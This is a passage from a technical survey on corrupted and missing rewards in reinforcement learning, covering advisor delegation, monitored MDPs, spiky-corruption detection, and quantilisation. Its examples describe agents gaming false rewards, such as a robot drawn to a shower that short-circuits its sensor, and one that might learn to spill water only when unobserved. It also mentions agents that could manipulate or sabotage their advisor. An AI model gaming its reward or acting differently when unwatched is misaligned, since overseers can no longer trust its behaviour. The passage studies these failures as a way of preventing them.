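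Decoupled feedback fails in the same way. The majority vote in Theorem 19 tolerates false readings that agree, but only if they come from at most $q$ states. If one faulty radio link serves ten rooms, $q$ must be at least ten, and the robot needs readings from more than 20 rooms. A person who overrates shiny floors does so wherever the robot asks, so every reading about shiny floors is false. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way.

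### Handing decisions to an advisor

An agent that can't check its rewards might still avoid the states where they are false. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) studies this approach with an agent that can hand any decision to an advisor. It allows for corrupt states in which neither the reward nor the advisor is reliable. A majority vote would be useless in those states, so the agent has to avoid them.

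The agent starts in an uncorrupt state and knows that its environment is one of a finite list. The candidate environments agree about the reward of any situation that is uncorrupt in all of them. The advisor must be what Kosoy calls locally sane, which means that in uncorrupt states:

- the advisor never takes an action that might lead to a corrupt state;
- the advisor never takes an action that permanently loses a significant amount of long-run value;
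- the advisor takes a nearly optimal action with a probability above some fixed $\epsilon$;
- some nearly optimal action is certain to avoid corrupt states, so that avoiding them costs little.

The agent keeps a probability for each candidate environment. At regular intervals it picks one at random according to these probabilities and plans as if that environment were the real one. It takes a planned action only if the advisor might take that action in every candidate that is still plausible, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor. Since the advisor never risks entering a corrupt state, the agent very probably won't either.

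Each delegation also provides information. Suppose that under one candidate, the shower is the only good room, so a locally sane advisor would go there with probability at least 0.1. If that candidate were true, the probability that the advisor never goes there in 50 delegations would be at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. If the advisor keeps avoiding the shower, the agent can soon discard the candidate, so it doesn't need to keep delegating.

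Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss is of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective planning horizon in steps. Leaving out constants, the loss per step is 0.1 with a horizon of 10,000 steps and 0.01 with a horizon of 100 million. This is slower progress than in ordinary problems, where total regret after $T$ steps is typically of order $\sqrt{T}$, which gives a loss of 0.01 per step after only 10,000 steps.

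In a comment under the essay, Michael Cohen asks whether the result covers only environments in which the agent can always get back to where it was. Cohen refers to a step in the proof that drops all states the agent can't reach from its starting point. But this step doesn't exclude traps, because the agent may be able to reach a trap from its starting point and then be unable to leave. Requiring the advisor to avoid permanent losses would also have little purpose in an environment without them.

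The assumptions about the advisor are a more serious limitation. A person who doesn't know that the shower short-circuits the sensor may well send the robot there, which violates the first condition. Kosoy calls the requirement unrealistic for people, because the advisor must already be able to avoid any catastrophe. The requirement is still weaker than the one in Kosoy's earlier essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where only the advisor knows the reward. In that essay, corruption includes sabotaging the advisor's channel to the agent, manipulating the advisor, and replacing the advisor with someone else. The advisor must avoid these events as if the agent would behave in the worst possible way after any of them.

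### When the agent sees only some of its rewards

Sometimes feedback is missing rather than false. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets its rewards from its owner and sensors in the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the spill is just as bad. A robot that treats a missing reward as zero could learn to spill water only when nobody is watching.

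A monitored MDP has two parts. The environment determines the true reward, and a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. For example, it may be on or off, the agent may have to press a button to switch it on, and the agent may receive a negative reward while it is on. The agent tries to maximise the sum of the environment's rewards, seen or unseen, and the monitor's rewards.

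The remedy resembles decoupled feedback. Because the monitor doesn't affect the true reward, the robot can learn while its owner is at home that spilling water is bad, and apply this when the owner is out. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may also be wrong, but for their main guarantees they assume a truthful monitor, which either shows the true reward or shows nothing. In the terms of Theorem 19, $q = 0$, so one observation of a fixed reward is enough to learn it.

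The agent still has to find the right conditions for observing rewards. Many algorithms explore by being optimistic about options they know little about. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a grid with a small coin nearby and a large coin further away, where the agent sees the coins' rewards only after pressing a button. Each step also has a visible cost that depends on the distance to the large coin. An optimistic agent that hasn't pressed the button assumes that both coins are equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one to end the costs sooner. Collecting the coin doesn't correct the mistake because the agent can't see the reward. To learn the best policy, the agent must first press the button, even though doing so seems to waste time.

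Some rewards may never be visible. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold, or left to something it can never see. The left path may lead to another snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold. The paper defines the best policy as the one that earns the most reward if every permanently invisible reward has its lowest possible value. The agent therefore takes the gold, even if the left path leads to the treasure.

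An agent that assumed the worst from the beginning would never discover rewards that are merely hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of episode. In some, the agent tries to see rewards it hasn't yet seen. In the others, it maximises reward and assumes the worst about those still unseen. To decide where to look, it uses an upper estimate of the chance of seeing a reward. After $n$ failed attempts, this estimate is

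$$1 - e^{-\beta/n},$$

where $\beta$ sets the level of confidence. With $\beta = 5$, it is 39% after 10 attempts, 5% after 100 and 0.5% after 1,000, so the agent gradually loses interest in rewards that never appear.

They prove an upper bound on the number of steps in which the agent is not close to the best worst-case policy. The bound is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If the monitor shows a reward only one time in 20, the bound is 20 times as large as if it always showed the reward. They also show that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable in a simpler bandit setting.

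On 48 benchmark tasks, Kazemipour and colleagues' method beat the best earlier algorithm on 43 and performed about equally well on the other five. In another test, some cells of a grid had an invisible reward of −10. The new method learned to avoid them, while the earlier algorithm kept visiting them. This result depended on the earlier algorithm's random initial estimates. They note that it would eventually learn to avoid such cells too if its initial estimates were pessimistic.

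These methods treat each state separately, so they learn nothing about an invisible reward from similar visible ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, train a neural network to predict invisible rewards from the ones the agent has seen. They test it on a simulated robot that earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. The robot learned nearly optimal behaviour even in some settings where no method that treats states separately could be sure of the best policy. But the network can also generalise too far, so that a robot that has seen rewards only for watering ferns may water a cactus.

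Their remedy is to train several reward models and choose actions according to the most pessimistic ones. Suppose eight of ten models predict a reward of 1 for watering the cactus and two predict −1. The average is 0.6, so an ordinary agent would water it. A cautious agent uses the average of the two lowest predictions, which is −1, and leaves the cactus alone. This works only if the models disagree. If all ten have learned from ferns that every dry plant needs water, the cautious agent will water the cactus too.

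## Can corrupted rewards be spotted because they break a smooth pattern?

An agent with ordinary feedback can catch some false rewards if it knows how much the true reward can change between similar states. If a garden thermometer shows 15 degrees at two o'clock, 40 a minute later and 15 a minute after that, the reading of 40 is almost certainly wrong, and we can tell without a second thermometer. Mancuso and colleagues call this kind of corruption "spiky". They show that an agent can find every corrupt state in a spiky CRMDP if it is given a suitable measure of distance between states.

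### What makes corruption spiky

Let $\mathrm{dist}(s,s')$ be the distance between two states. The first condition is that the true reward never changes faster than this distance:

$$|\dot R(s) - \dot R(s')| \leq \mathrm{dist}(s,s').$$

This is a Lipschitz condition. If two states are 0.1 apart, their true rewards differ by at most 0.1.

Observed rewards can break the rule. The violation between two states is the amount by which their observed rewards differ by more than the distance, or zero if they don't. Adding up the violations between $s$ and every state in a set $A$ gives the total violation

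$$V_A(s) = \sum_{s' \in A} \max\{0,\; |\hat R(s) - \hat R(s')| - \mathrm{dist}(s,s')\}.$$

(Mancuso and colleagues' printed formula has "min" where the method needs "max". With "min", a pair that breaks the rule would add nothing, and a pair that keeps it could add a negative number.)

Two sound states never violate the rule with each other, because their observed rewards are their true ones. Any violation therefore involves at least one corrupt state. The second condition makes the corrupt states stand out. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $\mathcal{G}$ the set of sound ones, then every corrupt state $c$ and every sound state $g$ must satisfy

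$$V_{\mathcal{G}}(c) > V_{\mathcal{S}}(g).$$

A corrupt state's violations with the sound states alone must add up to more than any sound state's total violations.

### How the algorithm finds the corrupt states

1. Visit every state and record its observed reward.
2. Calculate each state's total violation with all the others.
3. Sort the states from the highest total to the lowest.
4. If any two of the remaining states violate the rule, mark the first state on the list as corrupt and remove it.
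5. Repeat step 4 until no violations remain.

By the second condition, all the corrupt states come before all the sound ones in the list. While any corrupt state remains, all the sound states remain too, and the corrupt state has a violation with at least one of them, so the algorithm continues. Once the last corrupt state is gone, only sound states are left and the algorithm stops. It has then marked every corrupt state and no sound one, assuming at least one state was sound.

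The algorithm works without being given the number of corrupt states. It uses only the reward readings and the distances between states, so two spiky environments that match in both must have the same corrupt states. That is why the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't apply to this model. Assuming only that true rewards are smooth would not avoid the theorem, because the true rewards in the mirror environment are exactly as smooth as those in the original.

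### A grid with two false corners

Mancuso and colleagues tested the method on two small grids. One of them, Corners, has false rewards in corners of the grid. The table shows observed rewards for a similar four-by-four example, all correct except in two corners. The distance between two cells is the number of moves needed to get from one to the other.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
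|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 (true reward 6) | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Row 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 (true reward 6) |

An agent that maximises observed reward settles in a corner where the observed reward is 11 per step but the true reward is 6. It could have received a true reward of 9 per step in the top right.

The top left corner is one move from the 6 below it. Their readings differ by 5, which is 4 more than the limit for cells one move apart. Checking the other cells in the same way gives violations with eight sound cells. Their sizes are 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which total 17. The other corrupt corner has the same total by symmetry.

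A sound cell can violate the rule only with the two corrupt corners. The highest total for any sound cell is 4. The bottom left cell, for example, has this total because it is three moves from each corrupt corner and violates the rule by 2 with both. Since 17 is more than 4, the algorithm removes the two corrupt corners first and then finds nothing else to remove.

The agent can also narrow down the true reward of a corrupt state $s$ by using its sound neighbours:

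$$L(s) = \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \big[\hat R(g) - \mathrm{dist}(s,g)\big] \;\leq\; \dot R(s) \;\leq\; \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \big[\hat R(g) + \mathrm{dist}(s,g)\big] = U(s).$$

The true reward in the top left corner is at least 6, because the cell next to it has a 7, and at most 7, because the cell below it has a 6. No other cell gives a tighter bound. The true reward is 6, but the agent doesn't need to know that, because even 7 is less than the 9 it can get elsewhere.

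A false reading of 7 in that corner would go undetected, because it doesn't break the rule with any other cell. It would also do little harm, since it is only 1 too high.

### How much reward the agent can still lose

Suppose the agent replaces the reading in each corrupt state with the lower bound $L(s)$ and then finds the best policy for these corrected rewards. It never overrates a state, so in the earlier decomposition of regret only the underestimates count. If $d_{\pi^*}(s)$ is the share of time that the truly best policy spends in state $s$, the regret per step is at most

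$$\sum_{s \text{ corrupt}} d_{\pi^*}(s)\,\big[U(s) - L(s)\big].$$

If some optimal policy never enters a corrupt state, this sum is zero and the agent learns an optimal policy.

That condition is strong, and designers can't easily check it, because they would have to know both where the faults are and what the best behaviour is. Suppose the sensor in the top right cell of the grid is stuck at 0. The algorithm detects the fault because the neighbouring cells both show 8, but the agent can conclude only that the cell's true reward is between 7 and 9. If it assumes 7, it stays in a cell worth 8 and loses 1 per step for ever.

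In Mancuso and colleagues' other grid, OnTheWay, the corrupt cells lie on the agent's way to its goal. Their agent detected the corrupt cells and learned the best policy in both environments. It reached a true reward of 64, compared with 48 for an agent trained on the uncorrected rewards, but it needed about twice as much training data as an agent that saw the true rewards. These results confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold. Because the researchers designed the grids and supplied the distance, we can't infer from the results how often real environments are spiky.

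The method can fail badly when neighboring states have false readings. Suppose five states in a row are one unit apart and all have a true reward of 0, but every sensor except the middle one shows 5. The middle state's violations add up to 14, while every other state's total is at most 4. The algorithm removes the middle state, the only one with a correct reading, and then stops because the four remaining false readings agree perfectly.

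Labels have the same weakness when similar examples share an error, as when the annotator labels small fluffy dogs as cats. Drory and colleagues estimate that if a share $\gamma$ of the labels is wrong in this concentrated way, a classifier's accuracy falls to about $1-\gamma$.

### Labels that disagree with their neighbours

Comparing neighbours to find errors is much older in supervised learning. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) credits the basic rule to a 1972 paper by Wilson. The rule flags an example if most of its $k$ nearest neighbours have a different label.

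Bounds of the same form as $L$ and $U$ also appear in an earlier paper, *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013). It studies classifiers that extend labels of $+1$ and $-1$ smoothly from the training examples to all other inputs. The extension is a weighted average of the upper and lower bounds. Its slope is $2/g$, where $g$ is the distance between the closest two examples with different labels.

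One wrong label can make this slope much steeper. If a dog labelled "cat" is 0.01 away from a correctly labelled dog, the slope has to be 200. If ignoring that label widens the gap to 0.5, the slope falls to 4. When the data lie roughly along a line of length 1, this lowers the limit on the classifier's complexity in Gottlieb and colleagues' error bound from 3,200 to 64, but adds one training error. Their algorithm searches for the set of examples to treat as mislabelled that gives the best such trade-off. Both this algorithm and the spiky model need a distance between examples, but the algorithm chooses the slope from the data, while the spiky model needs it in advance.

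For images, the distance is usually measured between features, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces from each picture. In *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021) compared each image's label with those of its ten nearest neighbours, ranked the images by how well the labels matched, and flagged those with the worst matches.

Using more neighbours makes the majority label more reliable, as long as all the images belong to the same class. If 40% of labels are wrong, a majority of 6 labels is right 54% of the time and a majority of 21 is right 83% of the time. But a wider search is more likely to include images of other classes.

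The table shows how the choice of features affected the F1 score for detecting real human labeling errors in CIFAR-10. The F1 score is high only if most of the flagged labels are wrong and most of the wrong labels are flagged.

| Training of the network that supplies the features | Images whose ten neighbours all share their true class | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct CIFAR-10 labels | 99.4% | 98.4 |
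| Pictures with captions (CLIP) | 64.1% | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10 images without labels | 69.3% | 83.3 |
| Correct labels for a different set, CIFAR-100 | 18.6% | 60.2 |

Detection was nearly perfect with the features in the first row, but they come from a network trained on the correct labels, and anyone who had those wouldn't need to detect wrong ones. The middle rows are more encouraging because their features come from networks that never saw the noisy labels and still beat a standard method, which scored 55.9 using the predictions of a network trained on the noisy labels.

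Researchers disagree on whether to use the noisy labels when learning the distance between examples. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026), a method for recognising radio transmitters, learns its features without labels so that wrong labels can't distort them. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) takes features from a network trained on the noisy labels and argues that these features usually still separate the true classes. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared detectors that use only a classifier's behaviour during training and found that none was best in every setting.

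A correct label can also disagree with its neighbours, for example if the animal is rare or looks like another species. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) therefore also trains a model on the examples that agree with their neighbours, and accepts a suspicious label if the model predicts the same label. An agent in a CRMDP could do something similar, but a state that is truly much better than its neighbours violates the first condition, and the spiky model rules such states out.

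### Is a smooth reward the same as a fair classifier?

Mancuso and colleagues also connect their smoothness condition with a well-known definition of fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Their classifier gives each person $x$ a probability distribution $M_x$ over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of getting a loan. For any two people, it must satisfy

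$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |M_x(a) - M_y(a)| \leq \mathrm{dist}(x,y).$$

The left-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Mancuso and colleagues treat this condition as equivalent to a smooth true reward in the reinforcement learning version of a supervised task, but this is only partly right.

To compare smoothness with fairness, suppose the true reward for giving answer $a$ to input $x$ is $M_x(a)$, and giving the same answer to $x$ and $y$ leads to outcome states $\mathrm{dist}(x,y)$ apart. A smooth reward requires $|M_x(a) - M_y(a)| \leq \mathrm{dist}(x,y)$ for each answer. Fairness implies this, because no single answer's probability can differ by more than the total variation distance between $M_x$ and $M_y$.

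The reverse holds only for two or three answers. The differences between two distributions add up to zero, so with three answers the largest difference always balances the other two and equals the total variation distance. With four answers, the largest difference can be smaller than the total variation distance. For example, the distributions (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) differ by 0.3 on each answer, but their total variation distance is 0.6. If two inputs with these distributions are 0.3 apart, the reward is smooth but the classifier is unfair.

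A more basic difference, present even with two answers, is that the smoothness condition restricts the rewards, while the fairness condition restricts what the classifier does. Suppose two loan applicants are 0.02 apart, and the true reward for answering "yes" is 0.51 for the first and 0.49 for the second, with 0.49 and 0.51 for "no". These rewards are smooth, but the policy with the highest reward always accepts the first applicant and always rejects the second, so it treats them as unequally as possible. Conversely, a classifier that gives everyone the same distribution over answers is always fair, as Dwork and colleagues point out, even if the rewards are not smooth.

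### Who supplies the distance?

Both ideas require someone to know which cases are alike. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying access to the distance measure is one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and they expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it.

For rewards, the distance between states has to reflect how useful they are, which a floor plan doesn't show. The house robot's kitchen is worth 0.8 and its shower 0.1, so the two must be at least 0.7 apart. The shower's false reading of 1 differs from the kitchen's 0.8 by only 0.2, which that distance allows.

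We can add the hall and the landing, where the robot also does next to nothing and the true and observed rewards are both 0.1. If the designer sets the distance from each of these rooms to the shower at 0.05, the shower's false reward stands out because it differs from each of theirs by 0.9. With only one such room, the robot could tell that the two rewards conflicted but not which was wrong. But to choose those distances, the designer must already know that standing in the shower is about as useless as standing in the hall, and a designer who knew that might not need the algorithm.

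The result also depends on how much the designer allows the true reward to change per move. In the four-by-four grid, if the limit were 5, neither corrupt corner would break the rule. If it were only 0.5, neighbouring sound cells worth 7 and 8 would break the rule, and the algorithm would remove sound cells as well.

People could supply the distance by judging examples. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show people three robot behaviours, ask which two are most alike, and use the answers to learn features for predicting people's preferences. They aim to learn rewards from less data, not to detect false ones, and such comparisons don't determine how much the reward may change per unit of distance. In work on fairness, *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes Ilvento's proposal to consult a human arbiter. But *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded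 Awareness* (2018) notes that a method based on a limited sample of distances can't guarantee fair treatment of every pair of people.

Pairs whose distance should be close to zero are easier to find. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote the inputs to reward models in ways that should not change which of two answers is better, for example by paraphrasing them or adding spaces around punctuation. Many reward models failed this test. Swapping the formats of the final answers to mathematics problems lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

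Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On chat questions, this model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary reward model on the original inputs (90.5% versus 93.6%) but more accurate on altered ones (82.6% versus 78.3%). The training also helped with alterations other than paraphrases. However, a model that overrates long answers can still give an answer and its paraphrase the same score if they are equally long.

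Even a perfect distance can't expose an adversary who keeps the false rewards smooth. Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023), in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, study a learner that chooses from a continuous range of options, knows the distance between them and knows that the true reward is smooth. The adversary sees each choice and has a total budget of $C$ for changing the rewards. Kang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm has a regret over $T$ rounds of at least order

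$$C^{\frac{1}{z+1}}\, T^{\frac{z}{z+1}},$$

where $z$ measures how quickly the number of separate near-best regions grows as one looks more closely. With $z = 1$, a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, this is about 32,000, leaving out constants. The adversary can make the best region look as ordinary as its surroundings, and the learner then sees a flat pattern with no spike in it.

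## Does optimising less hard limit the damage?

An agent that can't tell which of its rewards are false can still reduce the risk by not always seeking the highest one. In the shower and lagoon examples, the false reward was the highest, so an agent that picked at random among many high-reward options would usually have avoided it. Quantilisation, which is based on this idea, limits how much an agent loses per step, but that loss isn't guaranteed to shrink as the agent runs longer.

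### Taylor's cost bound

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2015 as a safer alternative to maximising. The agent starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how often a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top share $p$ of the distribution and picks from that share at random. With $p = 1$ it imitates the person, and as $p$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

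MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives Taylor's main guarantee. An agent that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. The proof is short. If $D(a)$ is the base probability of action $a$, the quantiliser takes it with probability $Q(a) \leq D(a)/p$, because it discards some actions and scales up the rest by $1/p$. For any cost $c(a) \geq 0$, it follows that

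$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{p} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The designer doesn't need to know the costs. Suppose a human trader causes a market crash once in 10 million decisions, and a crash costs a million. The expected cost per decision is 0.1 for the trader and at most 10 for a quantiliser with $p = 0.01$. A maximiser that profits from crashes would cause one with every decision, at a cost of a million each time.

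No other strategy with the same guarantee scores higher. The guarantee has to hold even if one action causes all the damage, so no action can have a probability above $D(a)/p$. The best strategy within that limit gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as it allows.

MIRI lists repeated games among the weaknesses of quantilisation. The factor $1/p$ applies to each decision, so over six decisions a quantiliser with $p = 0.1$ may be a million times as likely as the person to produce a particular sequence. This matters if the harm comes from the sequence as a whole. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that it is unclear how to choose $p$. Lowering $p$ seems to improve performance but also increases the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

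### The bound for corrupt rewards

Everitt and colleagues adapt the idea to CRMDPs. Their agent walks at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, goes there and stays. They assume an easy environment, where high rewards are common and the agent can stay in any state.

Suppose there are $n$ states, all of them risky, and at most a share $\varepsilon = q/n$ are corrupt.

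1. In an easy environment, at least $(1-\delta)n$ states have a true reward of $\delta$ or more.
2. In the worst case, all $q$ corrupt states are worthless but have readings above the threshold. The agent then picks one of them with probability at most $q/((1-\delta)n) = \varepsilon/(1-\delta)$. If some of the corrupt states hid good rewards instead, this probability would be lower.
3. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least $\delta\,(1 - \varepsilon/(1-\delta))$. No policy can earn more than 1, so the regret per step is at most 1 minus this amount.
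4. A higher threshold selects better states but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-\delta)^2 = \varepsilon$, so the best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and the regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold | Guaranteed limit on regret per step |
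|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.968 | 0.062 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In the house with a thousand rooms, an exchange between two rooms gave the RL agent a regret of 0.999 per step. A quantiliser's expected regret there is at most 0.087. With the best threshold, it picks from 45 rooms, only one of which is corrupt, and its expected regret is about 0.044.

The bound is much less useful when corruption is common. True rewards in an easy environment average more than 1/2, so an agent that ignores its readings and settles in a random state has an expected regret below 0.5. The quantiliser's bound is below 0.5 only if fewer than about 8.6% of states are corrupt.

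The theorem doesn't show that the quantiliser's regret is sublinear, although Mancuso and colleagues describe it that way. If regret were sublinear, the average per step would go to zero. The bound of 0.062 per step is the same after a million steps as after a thousand, so it allows a total loss of 62,000 over the million. The agent settles permanently in one state and never finds out whether it chose badly.

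No agent could achieve sublinear regret under these assumptions. In the five-room house, two environments have identical readings, but the best room is room 5 in one and room 1 in the other. To achieve sublinear regret in both environments, an agent would have to spend nearly all its time in room 5 and also nearly all its time in room 1, which is impossible.

Random choice helps only because corruption tends to occur where the agent wants to go. Everitt and colleagues point out that random choice would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random. They compare choosing randomly to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, an algorithm that is usually fast but very slow on certain inputs.

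### Why ordinary randomness is not enough

Many reinforcement learning agents already act at random some of the time. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best but occasionally picks an action at random. A softmax agent may take any action but is more likely to take those that look better.

Everitt and colleagues give an example in which choosing actions at random doesn't help. A sound state has a reward just below 1, and a corrupt state has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Suppose one action leads to the sound state and 99 lead to the corrupt one. An agent that always acts at random spends 99% of its time in the corrupt state. An epsilon-greedy agent that acts at random in one step out of ten reaches the sound state about once in 1,000 steps. A quantiliser with a threshold of 1/2 chooses at random between the two states instead of among the 100 actions,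 so half the time it picks the sound state.

This protection depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If the designer counts 99 positions in the shower as separate states, each with a false reading of 1, the quantiliser will nearly always end up in the shower too.

### When the agent has to keep moving

In most tasks, an agent can't collect a high reward by staying in one state. Choosing at random among policies with high observed rewards may not limit the damage, because many of these policies could get their reward from the same corrupt state by different routes.

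Everitt and colleagues therefore look at where each policy's reward comes from. State $s$ contributes $d_\pi(s)\,\hat R(s)$ to the average observed reward of policy $\pi$, where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in $s$ and $\hat R(s)$ is the reward observed there. A set of states supports a policy at level $\delta$ if each state in it contributes at least $\delta$ divided by the size of the set. For example, suppose a robot walks round a loop of four rooms, spending equal time in each, and observes rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The second and fourth rooms each contribute 1/4, so together they support its policy at level 1/2.

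The general agent calculates these contributions for every policy and finds supporting sets of states that don't overlap. It then picks a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy that state supports. Policies that draw on many states are more likely to be chosen, and a single corrupt state affects them less. If the sets contain $m$ states in total, the regret per step is at most $1 - \delta(1 - q/m)$.

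Everitt and colleagues say this agent is for theory only. A grid with 25 tiles and five actions has about $3 \times 10^{17}$ policies to evaluate, even counting only those that always take the same action on a given tile. The guarantee is also weak if the agent has to travel between rewards. If it collects a reward of 1 in only one step out of ten, $\delta$ can't exceed 0.1, and the upper bound on regret is at least 0.9.

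### The grid experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantiliser on the 25-tile grid where Q-learning settled on the worthless corrupt tile. They used one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. The last row gives the calculated reward for an agent equally likely to settle on any tile above the threshold.

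| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Equal choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

The quantiliser beat both other agents in every setting, but its results varied widely between runs because each run tended to end on either a goal tile or the corrupt one.

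The formula gives a threshold of $1 - \sqrt{1/25} = 0.8$. This threshold worked best with four goal tiles and worst with one. The guarantee assumes that at least a fifth of the tiles, five out of 25, have a true reward of 0.8 or more. This is nearly true with four goal tiles, but with one, the agent has only two tiles to choose from, and one is corrupt.

The shortage of good tiles doesn't explain the whole failure, though. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles, whose reward is 0.1, so they should all give about 0.45 with one goal tile. The scores of 0.133 and 0.049 are too low to be bad luck over 100 runs. The agents probably didn't choose evenly between the two tiles.

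### Scores that are too low

Taylor's guarantee concerns harm that the score misses. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks what happens if the score also misses benefits. A quantiliser has the best possible guarantee if the score can overrate actions by any amount but never underrate them. If the score can also underrate them by any amount, only exact imitation has a guarantee. For example, a few demonstrations may bring a large benefit that the score doesn't count and that offsets harm done in the others. A quantiliser that keeps the top tenth by score may discard those few.

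Carey tested quantilisers on three games with flawed scores, using demonstrations from human players. The quantilisers beat reinforcement learning in all three. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward, a quantiliser that kept the top 1% did much better than plain imitation. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the guarantee covers an exact quantiliser, whereas these agents had to learn from samples. The top tenth of 380 recorded pinball games is only 38 games, which may be too few to learn from.

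### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models use a related method. They train a model to maximise the score from a reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. The standard penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

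where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy. A quantiliser limits the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ for every answer, while this penalty limits the average of its logarithm.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show when staying close to the reference policy guarantees an improvement. They assume that observed and true rewards have a correlation of $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They measure distance by the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, which is the average of $\pi/\pi_0 - 1$ under the new policy. If $\hat g$ and $g$ are the gains in observed and true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

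$$g \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\hat g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The formula comes from splitting the observed reward into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated error. The error's standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times that of the observed reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of that quantity's standard deviations. Subtracting the error's largest possible contribution from the gain in observed reward gives the formula.

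A quantiliser has $\chi^2 = 1/p - 1$, so we can calculate its guarantee from the formula. The table assumes a correlation of 0.8 and observed rewards that follow a bell curve.

| Share of answers kept | Gain in observed reward | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | +0.25 |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | +0.29 |
| Top tenth | 1.76 | −0.06 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | −4.1 |

Mild selection is certain to improve the true reward. Stronger selection keeps raising the observed reward, but whether it also improves the true reward depends on the errors.

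Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that a penalty should apply to the states a policy reaches and not just to the actions it chooses. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the observed reward favoured spending less on insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

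They compared penalties in five environments. The table gives true rewards, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
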